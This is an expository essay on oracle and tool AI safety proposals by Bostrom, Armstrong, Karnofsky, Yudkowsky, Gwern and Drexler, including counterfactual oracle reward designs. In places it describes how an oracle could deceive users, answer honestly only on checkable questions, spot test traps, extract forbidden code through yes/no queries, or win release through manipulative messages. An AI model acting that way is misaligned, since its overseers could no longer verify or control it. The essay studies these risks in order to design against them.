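Bostrom argues that an oracle that takes open-ended questions needs some measure of which true answers are informative. In his example, a superintelligent oracle is asked who will win the next election, and it truthfully replies with the projected position and momentum of every particle nearby.

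The drug company has a milder version of the problem. A drug that lowers average blood pressure by one point may have a real effect that no doctor would care about. Another may lower it by fifteen points but make elderly patients faint. Whether either drug "works" depends on what the company, the doctors and the patients want, and a useful answer has to leave out nearly everything else that is true about the drug. An oracle restricted to "yes" and "no" doesn't need a measure of informativeness, but whoever writes the question then has to decide which information matters.

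Even with a good definition, the designers would have to get it into the machine, and Armstrong describes a trade-off in how they might do so. If programmers write explicit rules, they can check that the oracle follows them, but the rules are likely to fail in cases nobody foresaw. If people instead train the oracle by rewarding good answers, it may pick up the spirit of what they mean by accuracy, but they can't easily tell what it has learned. Because the rewards come from people, the training also teaches the oracle which responses please them, and Armstrong warns that this is practice in manipulating them. A drug company's managers may well approve of confident figures, so an oracle that learned from their approval could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

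How much this matters depends on the kind of question. *Thinking inside the box* separates predictions from problems. "Will this drug lower blood pressure by ten points in the planned trial?" calls for a prediction, and the trial will eventually show the correct answer. "Find a drug that lowers blood pressure by ten points" is a problem that thousands of molecules might solve, including some with harmful effects the company never thought to exclude. Bostrom warns that a user who carries out an oracle's plan can cause the same unintended disaster as a machine that carried it out itself.

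One advantage of problems over predictions is that people can sometimes test a solution before relying on it. The 2012 paper recommends questions whose answers people can check and whose consequences they can reverse. Mathematical proofs are the best case. Finding a proof may take insight beyond any human, but a simple program can check each step, so Bostrom thinks even an oracle that nobody trusts could be useful for mathematics. A new drug is harder to check, but the company can try it on cells, then animals, then a few volunteers, and can stop at any stage. The release of a genetically engineered mosquito, by contrast, may be impossible to reverse.

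Many answers are expensive to check, and for these both Bostrom and Armstrong suggest checking a random sample. Armstrong adds that people should choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't tell which answers they will examine. Suppose the oracle has answered 100,000 questions and the company checks 1,000 of the answers thoroughly and finds no mistakes. If 0.3% of all the answers were wrong, the chance of such a clean result would be

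0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

so the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. That still allows up to 300 wrong answers. It is also poor protection against an oracle that misleads people only when a great deal is at stake. If exactly one of the 100,000 answers is false, the sample has a 1% chance of including it. Bostrom identifies a further limit: a deceptive oracle might answer correctly whenever it expects that people could check, so a perfect record on checkable questions says little about the others.

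Armstrong also considers testing the oracle's motives directly, by leaving something valuable, such as extra computing resources, where the oracle could take it against instructions. He thinks this is useful early in development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap.

### Asking for the design of a safe AI

The most ambitious use the 2012 paper considers is asking the oracle to design a safe AI in a form that people can check. The oracle might supply a program and a proof that the program has some safety property. A separate program could then verify the proof, so nobody would have to trust the oracle's motives.

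The difficulty is that people have to state the property to be proved. A proof that a machine will never injure anyone is only as good as its definition of injury. This is the accuracy problem again, but here a mistake might be irreversible.

Bostrom describes a more modest version, in which people bring their own design and ask the oracle whether the design has a serious flaw, with an explanation of at most twenty words. Engineers can look for a flaw that the oracle names, but they have much less to check if it replies that there is none. Bostrom would also limit how many such questions people ask and how much of the answers they read, because every message gives an untrustworthy oracle another chance to manipulate them.

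Limiting an oracle to short answers does little to stop users who want a dangerous design. Bostrom points out that an oracle restricted to "yes" and "no" could still provide the code of an AI that carries out commands, if someone asked about each binary digit in turn. A one-megabyte program has eight million digits, so at one question per second this would take about three months. Resetting the oracle between questions would hinder the user slightly, because every run would have to arrive at the same program. The user could avoid this problem by including the digits so far in each new question.

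### Comparing several oracles

Bostrom and Armstrong both propose building several slightly different oracles, preventing them from communicating, and asking them all the same question. In Bostrom's version, people see the answers only if they all agree. He compares the truth to a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without discussing it because it stands out. For example, two friends who have to meet in a city but have not agreed on a place may both go to the main railway station. There are many ways to depart from the truth, and oracles with different hidden aims may not pick the same one.

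How well this works depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose two oracles both have reason to mislead the company about a drug's chemistry, and each picks at random from 1,000 equally suitable false explanations. They will agree only once in a thousand times. If the question allows only "yes" or "no", there is just one false answer, so two misleading oracles will always agree. Having few suitable answers makes it easier for honest oracles to agree, as Bostrom notes, but it also makes it easier for dishonest ones.

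Comparing answers can also catch honest mistakes if the oracles make them independently. Suppose three oracles answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. All three will be right on 72.9% of questions and wrong on 0.1%, so only about one unanimous answer in 730 is false. Now suppose they all learned from the same published trials. Companies often leave failed trials unpublished, and suppose this makes all three oracles too optimistic, and therefore wrong, on 5% of questions. Even if their mistakes on the other 95% remain independent, about one unanimous answer in 15 is now false.

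Bostrom accepts this weakness, writing that review by several oracles gives no protection when they all fail in the same way, as they might if they had the same formal specification of a good answer. A shared motive would cause similar trouble. If the company scores every oracle over a long run of questions, they would all benefit from faster computers, and they could easily all hint that the company should buy some without communicating with each other. Limiting each oracle's goal to a single question therefore makes comparing their answers more reliable than small differences in code do, because it removes a shared reason to slant the answers in the same direction.

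### How much an oracle has to understand

A more basic objection is that an oracle able to understand people's questions would already need most of what makes an agent safe, so building the oracle first would save little work. A reader commenting on *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that a useful oracle must get closer to the right target than its designers can, but must not reach it, because an oracle that did would already be a safe AI. The reader compares this to designing a machine that finds a needle in a haystack and then drops it.

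The comparison confuses understanding what people value with having those values as goals. Russell makes a related point when he says that machines that learn from human misconduct need not copy it, just as criminologists don't become criminals by studying crime. A machine could likewise understand what patients want from a drug and use this only to interpret the question. Bostrom also thinks an oracle needs less understanding of human intentions than a genie, which carries out commands, or a sovereign, which pursues its own aims.

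This reply works best for predictions. To estimate whether average blood pressure will fall by ten points, an oracle needs to know pharmacology and have a clear description of the trial, but it doesn't need to judge how bad a stroke is compared with a fainting fit. If the company asks for the best treatment, the oracle has to make that comparison or leave it to the company. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether the oracle considers the consequences of its answers and cares about those consequences as its users do, so that it would warn users who were about to lose something they value.

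Grace explains in *Superintelligence 15* why such warnings are hard to rely on. The future is too large to describe in full, so a machine has to choose which details of a plan to mention. A machine that understood its user's values perfectly would not propose a bad plan, and one that misunderstood them without knowing how would not know which details to point out. A preview of the plan helps only when the machine can tell that a particular feature might bother the user but is unsure whether it would.

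Armstrong's companion paper calls a safe oracle "strictly" easier than a safe autonomous AI. It later says that writing down a goal that provably prevents harm is not much simpler for an oracle, and that anyone who could do so could probably build a safe general AI directly. Both claims can be true if the oracle's safety comes from resets, restricted questions and checks on its answers instead of a full account of human values, but the oracle would then be safe only while those precautions hold.

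Narrow oracles avoid much of this difficulty. Bostrom imagines a mathematical oracle that accepts questions only in a formal language and instantly solves problems that would take the world's mathematicians a century. It would not need to know about psychology or politics, so it would be poorly equipped to manipulate anyone, and "correct" has an exact meaning in mathematics. The 2012 paper considers narrow oracles less risky for similar reasons, and it also advises against asking an oracle socially divisive questions. However, writers on Arbital doubt that the safest kind would help enough. They think people might be able to build a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but they can't see how to use it to save the world.

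How well an oracle must understand human values depends on what people plan to ask it. It needs relatively little understanding to predict the outcome of a trial or prove a theorem, but a great deal to design an AI that everyone can live with. This is a problem for the "oracle first" plan, because its largest promised benefit is help with designing such an AI. Some useful questions fall in between, such as whether a proposed design has a particular mathematical flaw. The plan looks most sensible if people can break the larger design problem into questions of that kind.

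The two papers' verdicts differ in tone. The abstract of *Thinking inside the box* says an oracle AI "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". The companion paper finds strong grounds for steering research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles, but describes its review of control methods as generally discouraging.

### The first owner

Even an oracle that has no hidden aim and works as its designers intended could let its owner dominate everyone else. The drug company could ask which of its rivals' drugs will fail, which companies' shares will rise, and which arguments will move a particular regulator. A government could ask about weapons. Bostrom thinks the advantage could be decisive, and Yudkowsky is uneasy about people pursuing merely human strategies with powers that no human could have invented.

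One precaution is to let the oracle accept questions only from an authorised body, but Bostrom notes that others might corrupt or blackmail that body. He also suggests an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that answering would have catastrophic consequences, according to some rough criteria. This could stop the worst requests, but the oracle would then decide whether to answer partly by predicting the effects of its answer. To that extent, it would select outputs for their results, as an agent does. Someone would also have to write the criteria, and the groups in Armstrong's argument would disagree about them.

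The danger from owners changes Bostrom's comparison of the three types. If control of the machine were the only concern, he would rank oracles as safest, then genies, then sovereigns. People can confine an oracle and limit its ambitions. They can confine a genie only in part, because it needs some means of carrying out commands. Bostrom also sees little point in letting a confined genie build something when an oracle could supply a blueprint for people to inspect. A genie's "stop" command may also fail, because a genie that has adopted its current command as a final goal would disregard an order to abandon it.

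A sovereign allows neither kind of precaution, but it might protect people from its owner. Its designers could give it an aim such as doing whatever is fairest, without knowing in advance what that would involve, and build it to resist anyone who later tried to redirect it. No person or group would then have special influence over the outcome. But if the designers got the aim wrong, the same resistance would prevent them from correcting it. Bostrom's doubt about oracles therefore concerns the people who control them at least as much as the machines, and he concludes that ranking these systems by safety is difficult and needs more research.

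### How long the lead would last

Russell recommends an oracle as an emergency measure. He would build one if he knew superintelligence was a decade away, because an oracle is simpler than a general-purpose system and its makers would have a better chance of controlling it in the time available. In the long run, he prefers a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour, which would give the machine a reason to let them switch it off.

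People may not get ten years' notice. Russell recounts that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a scientific meeting on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The idea came without warning, but the engineering took nearly twelve years, until the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. With AI, the interval would depend on how much new hardware and testing the decisive idea required.

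Even with ten years' notice, an oracle can help only in the time between the first good oracle and the first uncontrolled superintelligence, and building the oracle may shorten that time. Bostrom thinks whoever can build a fully general oracle can probably build an AI with a decent grasp of human intentions. A rival who copied the work could leave out the resets and the single-question goal. If the oracle takes eight of the ten years to build and a rival then needs six months to turn the same methods into an agent, the lead is six months rather than two years.

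Competition would also put pressure on the careful owner. Russell expects companies to cut corners when their survival depends on being first, and he sees the same pressure between nations, since a country that kept advanced AI to itself could outcompete any rival. Grace adds that human oversight may slow closely supervised systems too much for them to keep up with independent ones, even if the delay is a small drawback compared with a catastrophe. But Russell also argues that one careless company could ruin its whole industry, which gives the others an economic reason to enforce safety standards, and that the inventor of human-level AI would lose nothing by sharing it. Armstrong thinks it unlikely that anyone can persuade the world to back away from AI research.

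Checking the oracle's answers would also use up part of the lead. If a thorough check takes one expert one working day, 1,000 checks would occupy ten experts for 100 working days, or almost five months. With a six-month lead, the company would have about one month left to act on what it had learned. It could hire more experts, but checking a proposed design for a safe superintelligence might take far longer than a day, and some of that work has to be done in sequence.

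## The dispute over tool AI, 2012 to 2019

The precautions Bostrom and Armstrong proposed are mostly for a machine that may have goals of its own. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why a powerful machine should have goals at all. His post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity whose researchers, including Yudkowsky, hoped to give a superhuman AI safe goals. Karnofsky objected that they had neglected the simpler option of building software that works out what to do and shows people the result.

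Karnofsky had discussed the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who thought well of the institute's work. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited phone call followed by emails, Karnofsky sketched the machine as two lines of code, one that predicts the results of a hypothetical action and one that prints the prediction. Tallinn replied that this would be unstable, because anyone could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. The master program might repeatedly query the predictor to find which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send it. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world.

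### The route planner

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. Suppose a driver asks for the way to the airport. The program finds routes that take 34, 38 and 41 minutes, and displays the fastest. If the driver dislikes it, she can change the settings or choose another route.

Karnofsky describes a tool as following two steps. It first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. An agent takes the same first step but then carries out the action, as a self-driving car would by taking the 34-minute route.

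The tool scores roads, and neither of its steps is an instruction to get the driver to the airport. It would print the same screen for a driver who was sure to ignore it. Karnofsky therefore saw no reason to expect trickery. The tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong route first, but it would have nothing to gain from misleading anyone.

He argued that programmers can replace "execute" with "display" wherever they can separate planning from acting, which they can do with nearly all modern software. A tool that lacked information could recommend collecting more and explain why. A tool could also improve its own program for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving people with a better tool.

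### A plan no one can check

Yudkowsky replied the same year that a safe tool would be very hard to build and would need much the same expertise as a safe agent, because "just show people the plan" doesn't describe the hard parts. He didn't deny that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent.

One hard part is the search, because there are too many possible routes for Google Maps to score them all. Two choices at each of 60 junctions would give about a billion billion routes, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 36 years. Route planners use shortcuts, such as exploring the most promising roads first, and some of the faster methods guarantee only a route close to the best. The route on the screen therefore depends on the search method as well as the score.

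For harder problems, finding a good search method is most of the work. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outdid humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. It would do all of this during Karnofsky's first step, before displaying anything.

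The search can also find plans with effects that nobody asked for. A driver who asks for the fastest route may get one that crosses a flooded field, because the score measures only travel time. She can see the field on the map and use her own knowledge of roads to choose another route.

The tool might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. Yudkowsky pointed out that people might be unable to verify even that the protein would fold into the predicted shape. The full explanation of why it should work may be like that of a move by the chess computer Deep Blue, which is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If the search scored proteins only on how much they shrink tumours, the top-scoring one might also damage the heart after five years. Nobody could see this in the DNA sequence, and trials might reveal it, but perhaps only after those five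 years.

The obvious fix, requiring explanations that people can understand, could turn the tool into an agent. Programmers designed the route planner's display in advance. For the protein, the tool might have to consider many possible explanations, predict what the biologists would believe after reading each one, and choose the one that left them with the most accurate beliefs.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks the machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that he will certainly die of it soon. In despair, he takes his own life, which eliminates the disease without any spending on treatment.

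This machine no longer fits Karnofsky's design, because it chooses its words for their effect on the patient. The example is a good warning to designers who want to make a tool more helpful, but it doesn't show that a plain planner would manipulate anyone. Karnofsky answered that programmers had often made complicated software understandable, and that Google Maps gives useful directions without reasoning as people do. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to support a conclusion about a machine more capable than a human brain.

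A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes another way an honest planner can lead to an agent. When someone asks a tool AI for the best plan using the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else the person has. If the drug company asks for the cheapest way to run a trial, the top-ranked plan may be to let the AI run it. The AI can recommend this without any desire for freedom. The company can refuse, but it may be rejecting the best plan.

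### Gwern's economic claim

The essayist Gwern (2016) based a general argument on that temptation in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools and will beat them commercially, two claims that need different evidence.

The economic claim is partly about delay. As software improves, its owner gains more by letting it act without waiting for a person's approval. Suppose software takes nine minutes to plan a delivery and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves one minute in ten, which may not be worth the risk. If better software cuts the planning to six seconds, approval takes 60 of the 66 seconds, and removing it makes the process eleven times faster.

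Human approval may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. A person who approves plans she can't assess slows the system down without making it much safer.

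Customers also tend to want results more than advice. Gwern writes that people would rather arrive without driving than get good directions from Google Maps. He expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the change in some fields, but he thinks the pressure will always be there.

Karnofsky had already considered that people might build agents to outrace their rivals. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do this would probably ignore research on safe goals too, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Such measures may be good policy, but his argument doesn't weaken Gwern's forecast.

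In a later addition to the essay, Gwern cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted a viewer's next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. In 2019 the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". This is a company's account of its own product, but it is a real case of a system doing better commercially because it chose its outputs for their effects on people.

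### Gwern's technical claim

Gwern's technical claim is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose its own data, computations and experiments. Suppose a chemical kills cells above some dose between 0 and 1,024 milligrams, and a laboratory wants to find that dose to within one milligram. If it chooses all its test doses in advance, it needs about a thousand. If it tests 512 milligrams first, then 256 or 768 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, it needs only ten. Gwern cites results in which choosing examples this way reduces the number needed to reach an error rate ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

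Similarly, a network that can decide which parts of an image to examine, and for how long, can spend its computation on the difficult parts. Gwern's best-known example of choosing experiments is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and exploring positions that the records didn't contain.

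Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can also act when acting helps. He acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. The proof concerns the best achievable performance, so it doesn't show that the agents people actually train will outperform tools.

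The examples support a narrower conclusion than Gwern's title suggests. The laboratory's program selects each dose for what the result will reveal, so it is an agent in a small way, but it aims at nothing beyond the next reading from the dish. AlphaGo's moves affected only a simulated board. Both cases show that choosing experiments speeds up learning, but not that a system becomes smarter by pursuing wide-ranging goals in the world. Karnofsky's design would allow a tool some safe, preset ways of collecting data, and it could request the rest from people. That would slow its learning, and how much this matters depends on whether the subject allows cheap, harmless experiments.

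Gwern also warns that a tool trained on records of expert work, and never allowed to experiment, may give terrible advice in an unfamiliar situation even if it has no harmful goals. Those records contain few examples of the worst mistakes because experts avoid them.

Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a tool. Google wants user traffic and advertising revenue, and he assumes that it constantly tests versions of the program on users and keeps those that increase use. When drivers follow the directions, road traffic changes, and their phones report the new conditions. He therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent". He infers this from Google's commercial interests and doesn't document how the company tunes its route calculations. If he is right, the route calculation could work exactly as Karnofsky described, while Google and its software together selected outputs for their effect on drivers.

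### Drexler's services

In 1993, Vinge criticised Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines. Drexler later challenged the assumption that very capable AI would be a single machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing collection of systems that each perform a task, which he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set out the reasoning. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that machines can gradually take over. Because these include the tasks involved in developing AI, AI technology can speed up its own improvement without any single machine rewriting itself.

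For the drug company, one service might propose molecules, another estimate their toxicity and a third design the trial. Each would stop once it delivered its result. If the company then needed software to read heart scans, a development service would build it.

The development service is Drexler's answer to an argument for general AI that Bostrom made in 2014. Bostrom wrote that nobody could create special-purpose software for every job in a modern economy, and that the jobs would change before anyone finished. Drexler replies that a system able to develop any new service on request already has the generality that people want. He still expects agents to exist, but said in a talk at EA Global (2018) that in his picture they "are not central, they are products".

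Drexler also disputes the economic claim. Customers pay for services, so he thinks a single general agent would offer them no compelling extra value. People can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop, so their supervision need not slow it down. In the delivery example, a manager would set the rules and review the records without approving each delivery. Drexler treats applications that act on the world as a separate problem with different concerns. He also expects competition to give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines, even if they delegate many smaller ones.

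Drexler's most useful distinction for oracles is between advice that is good if people follow it and advice designed to make people follow it. Suppose the driver has a 50% chance of taking the recommended 34-minute route and otherwise takes the 41-minute motorway. If a system scores its messages by when she arrives, an honest recommendation gives an expected journey of

(0.5 × 34) + (0.5 × 41) = 37.5 minutes

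If a system is designed to minimise a driver's journey time, and a false warning that the motorway is closed would cut that time to 34 minutes, the system has an incentive to lie. A system that scores each route by how long it would take if she chose it gets 34 and 41 minutes whatever she decides, so it gains nothing from the false warning. Drexler therefore suggests that oracles offer options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

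The distinction addresses the worry about manipulation better than the worry about plans that nobody can check. A system can honestly score a protein on the assumption that doctors use it, and still miss the heart damage if nobody included the heart in the score. Drexler proposes dividing the work into smaller tasks with separate checks. This should catch more mistakes, provided someone thinks to ask for a check on the heart.

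Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that services could be safer and easier to control than general-purpose agents, but warns that malicious people could misuse them and that it would be hard to make them serve broadly beneficial ends. Drexler also lists misuse as a risk, and adds that services could help people build dangerous agents and that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging need further study. Such behaviour could emerge, for example, from Tallinn's master program, a simple program with a goal that could call on hundreds of services, each of which did only its own task.

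A later post, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, argues that people who could build safe general systems could probably use the same methods to build unsafe agents, whether or not the safe systems had tools as components. It also quotes Drexler's clarification that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

### What each side predicted

The disputants made several predictions that later events could test:

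- Karnofsky thought that people's "default picture" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every relevant way, should be a system that can run as a tool. In 2011 he had written that connecting a planner to something that carries out its plans, as one might connect Google Maps to a car, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".
- In Karnofsky and Tallinn, Karnofsky also expected that in any given field a person working with a computer would surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. He doubted that trial and error could produce general intelligence, because he thought it would need a perfect simulation of the real world. He expected people to have to understand and formalise intelligence first.
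- Yudkowsky predicted that a planner able to outdo humanity at hard problems would need to do original research and write its own code, and that people would have to take many of its answers on faith. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* has since added the prediction that training AIs to be more effective will tend to make them behave more like agents.
- Gwern predicted that users would systematically prefer agents to tools unless the agents were considerably worse. He also expected the best agents to match or beat the best tools at purely intellectual work, by a margin that would probably grow with more computing power, more data and harder tasks.
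- Drexler predicted that AI research would accelerate through many specialised systems under human guidance, and that services with general superintelligent abilities would probably exist before strongly self-modifying agents did. He expected those agents to become less useful even as they became easier to build.

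## Reward rules that remove the gain from escape, 2017 to 2025

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs in which the oracle is an agent, but its reward is chosen so that it gains nothing by escaping. Karnofsky had wanted a planner without goals, and Bostrom and Armstrong had mostly wanted to restrict a machine that might have them. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle of unlimited intelligence because nobody knows how capable such systems will become or how easily text can manipulate people. A design that works against the most capable oracle should also work against weaker ones.

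In their model, people ask one question and the oracle picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the run, but at least one, labelled e, eventually leads to the oracle's release, perhaps through a bribe, a threat or an answer with some unnoticed effect on the world. Release earns the highest reward. Suppose a correct answer about the blood-pressure drug earns 1 point and release earns 100. A reward-maximiser that can identify e will always choose it, even if it knows the correct answer about the drug.

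Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, without arguing for it, that such a message exists, and look for a reward rule that gives the oracle no reason to send it. Ending the oracle's run before anyone reads its answer would be enough, since nothing the readers did could then affect its reward. But if every answer earned the same reward, the oracle would have no reason to give a good one either.

### Points for unread answers

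Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, rewards good answers only when nobody reads them. After the company submits its question, a random device decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding the answer an erasure event, E. Suppose an erasure happens once in 100 questions. In the other 99 cases, the operators end the oracle's run with a reward of 0 and only then read the answer. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the trial's result, and rewards the oracle according to how close its forecast was.

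The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

F is the quantity the company asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that compares o with F. I_E equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. For the drug, F can be 1 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected value of F is the probability of success.

S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true estimate gives the best expected score, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose the oracle believes the drug has a 70% chance of success and loses points equal to the size of its error. Saying 0.7 costs it (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42 on average, while saying 1 costs only 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so it would claim to be certain. Squaring the error fixes this:

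expected loss from saying 0.7 = (0.7 × 0.3²) + (0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.21

expected loss from saying 1 = (0.7 × 0²) + (0.3 × 1²) = 0.30

Every figure other than 0.7 loses more than 0.21. Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a recipe for making such rules from any smooth curve g that bends upwards:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

where g′(o) is the slope of the curve at o. To find the expected score, draw the straight line that touches the curve at o and read off its height at the true expected value of F. The curve lies above this line everywhere except where they touch, so the oracle gets the highest score by choosing o equal to the true expected value.

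The expected reward for an answer o is then

expected reward = P(E) × (expected S(F, o) given E) + (1 − P(E)) × 0

The second term is zero for every answer. P(E), the probability of an erasure, multiplies the first term by the same amount whatever the oracle says, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The best answer is therefore the one with the highest expected score after an erasure. Nobody reads the answer in that case, so it can't influence F, and the proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal. The best answer is the expected value of F given E, which is the forecast for a world in which nobody sees it.

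If the oracle sends e instead, then in 99 cases out of 100 somebody reads it and perhaps obeys it, but the oracle's run has already ended with 0 points, so release adds nothing to its reward. In the remaining case nobody reads the message, and the checker gives it a poor score. An honest forecast therefore has a higher expected reward, even if e were certain to get the oracle released.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* confirms this by diagramming the design with arrows from causes to effects. A system has an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to its reward. No arrow leads to the reward when people read the answer, because the reward is then always 0, and no arrow leads from the answer to the outside world when the system can earn a reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches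 the same conclusion with a diagram that shows the actual world beside one in which nobody reads the answer, and connects only the second to the reward.

Because the oracle gains no reward from persuasion, its answers don't have to be short. The company could ask for forecasts of blood pressure, side effects and drop-outs together, hide them all in the same erasure, and add up the scores. It could also ask which side effect will be the most common and how likely that is. With o² as the curve g, the oracle earns the most by naming the most likely candidate. After an erasure, naming a side effect with a 50% chance of being the most common earns an expected 0.5² = 0.25, while naming one with a 30% chance earns 0.3² = 0.09.

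### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. After an erasure, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people read the forecast, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, a forecast of 6 leads to

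(0.7 × 6) + (0.6 × 6) = 7.8

The network's error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not in the others, because the network had learned to forecast what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. Once it has learned this perfectly, whenever a forecast is published, the company's actual profit is 1.3 times the forecast. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the average squared error for published forecasts settles at about 19.

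The experiment demonstrates the scoring rule but doesn't test whether the design prevents escape. The network only matched 26 labels to 26 numbers, and it had no way to escape and no message that could persuade anyone.

The network also learned only from erased episodes, which would be a serious drawback outside a simulation. If a system needed 5,000 scored answers and the company erased one in 100, the system would have to answer 500,000 questions. Records of finished trials could supply much of this feedback.

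### The world without readers

How much a counterfactual answer misleads people depends on the question. A molecule's effect on blood pressure is much the same whoever reads the forecast, but the company's share price could move within minutes of a forecast being read. Counterfactual answers are the right kind for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. A counterfactual oracle can describe the factory fire that will happen if nobody reads its answer, and the company can then prevent it. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published answers would have a reason to mention only disasters that nobody could stop.

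Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that reading the answer makes its premise false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the forecast "describes the wrong world". This seems right for share prices, and the design itself offers no remedy. A reader who knew exactly how investors would react could correct the forecast from 6 to 7.8, but hardly anybody knows this outside an experiment. Heitzig prefers to ask for answers that remain true after people have read them, though this raises a separate problem, because several answers may pass that test.

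The company also has to ask about something that an automatic system can check later. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the question "will this medical treatment work", which gets a useful answer only if people test the treatment after an erasure. The company must therefore be willing to pay for a trial of a drug on which it has received no advice. If it tends to cancel those trials, the checker has nothing to score, and the quality of the answers people read depends on those scores.

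Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate it. The first oracle would then forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, when the company wanted a forecast for a world in which they read neither. The company can avoid this problem by not asking a second oracle, provided it keeps to that rule when two hundred million dollars are at stake.

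The checker must be automatic, because a human judge would be a reader, and secure, because the oracle's output still reaches it. An output that could corrupt the scoring program would be a new version of e. For a numerical forecast, engineers can make such corruption very difficult by accepting only a number between 0 and 1 and taking the outcome from a source chosen in advance. No comparable fix exists for a question such as "how should we design a safe AI?", because somebody has to read the answer to judge it.

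*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that erases answers only in the planning world, the model the system uses to choose its answer. The company can then read every real answer, but the forecast depends on how accurately that model represents a world in which nobody reads the answer.

### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but removes e from the list. The operators list the answers they consider safe, and the oracle has to choose one. They can do this by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

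The reward must cover only one answer. Otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but add up to a dangerous message. Suppose the company lists five drugs and asks which will sell best next year. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward that falls evenly with rank. Naming the top seller earns 1 point, the second 0.75, and the last nothing. The score depends on what happens after people read the answer, so the oracle still has an incentive to influence sales as far as a single name can.

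They therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, for which the best answer is the same whether the oracle replies or stays silent. Suppose drug A would sell 10 million packs and drug B 8 million if the oracle said nothing, and being named adds 1 million. A sells more than B whichever one the oracle names, so A is the only good answer. If being named adds 5 million, B is also a good answer, because naming it would raise its sales to 13 million, against 10 million for A. The oracle's answer would then help determine which drug sells more. The company has to know roughly how strong this effect is before it asks, and it may not.

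An oracle that must choose from a short list of answers can still handle some questions with no obvious correct answer. To find the most promising research project, a funder could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the comparison of the two projects to be entirely subjective. Relying on human judgment is less of a risk here than with an unrestricted oracle, because this oracle can influence the judges only through the name of the project it picks.

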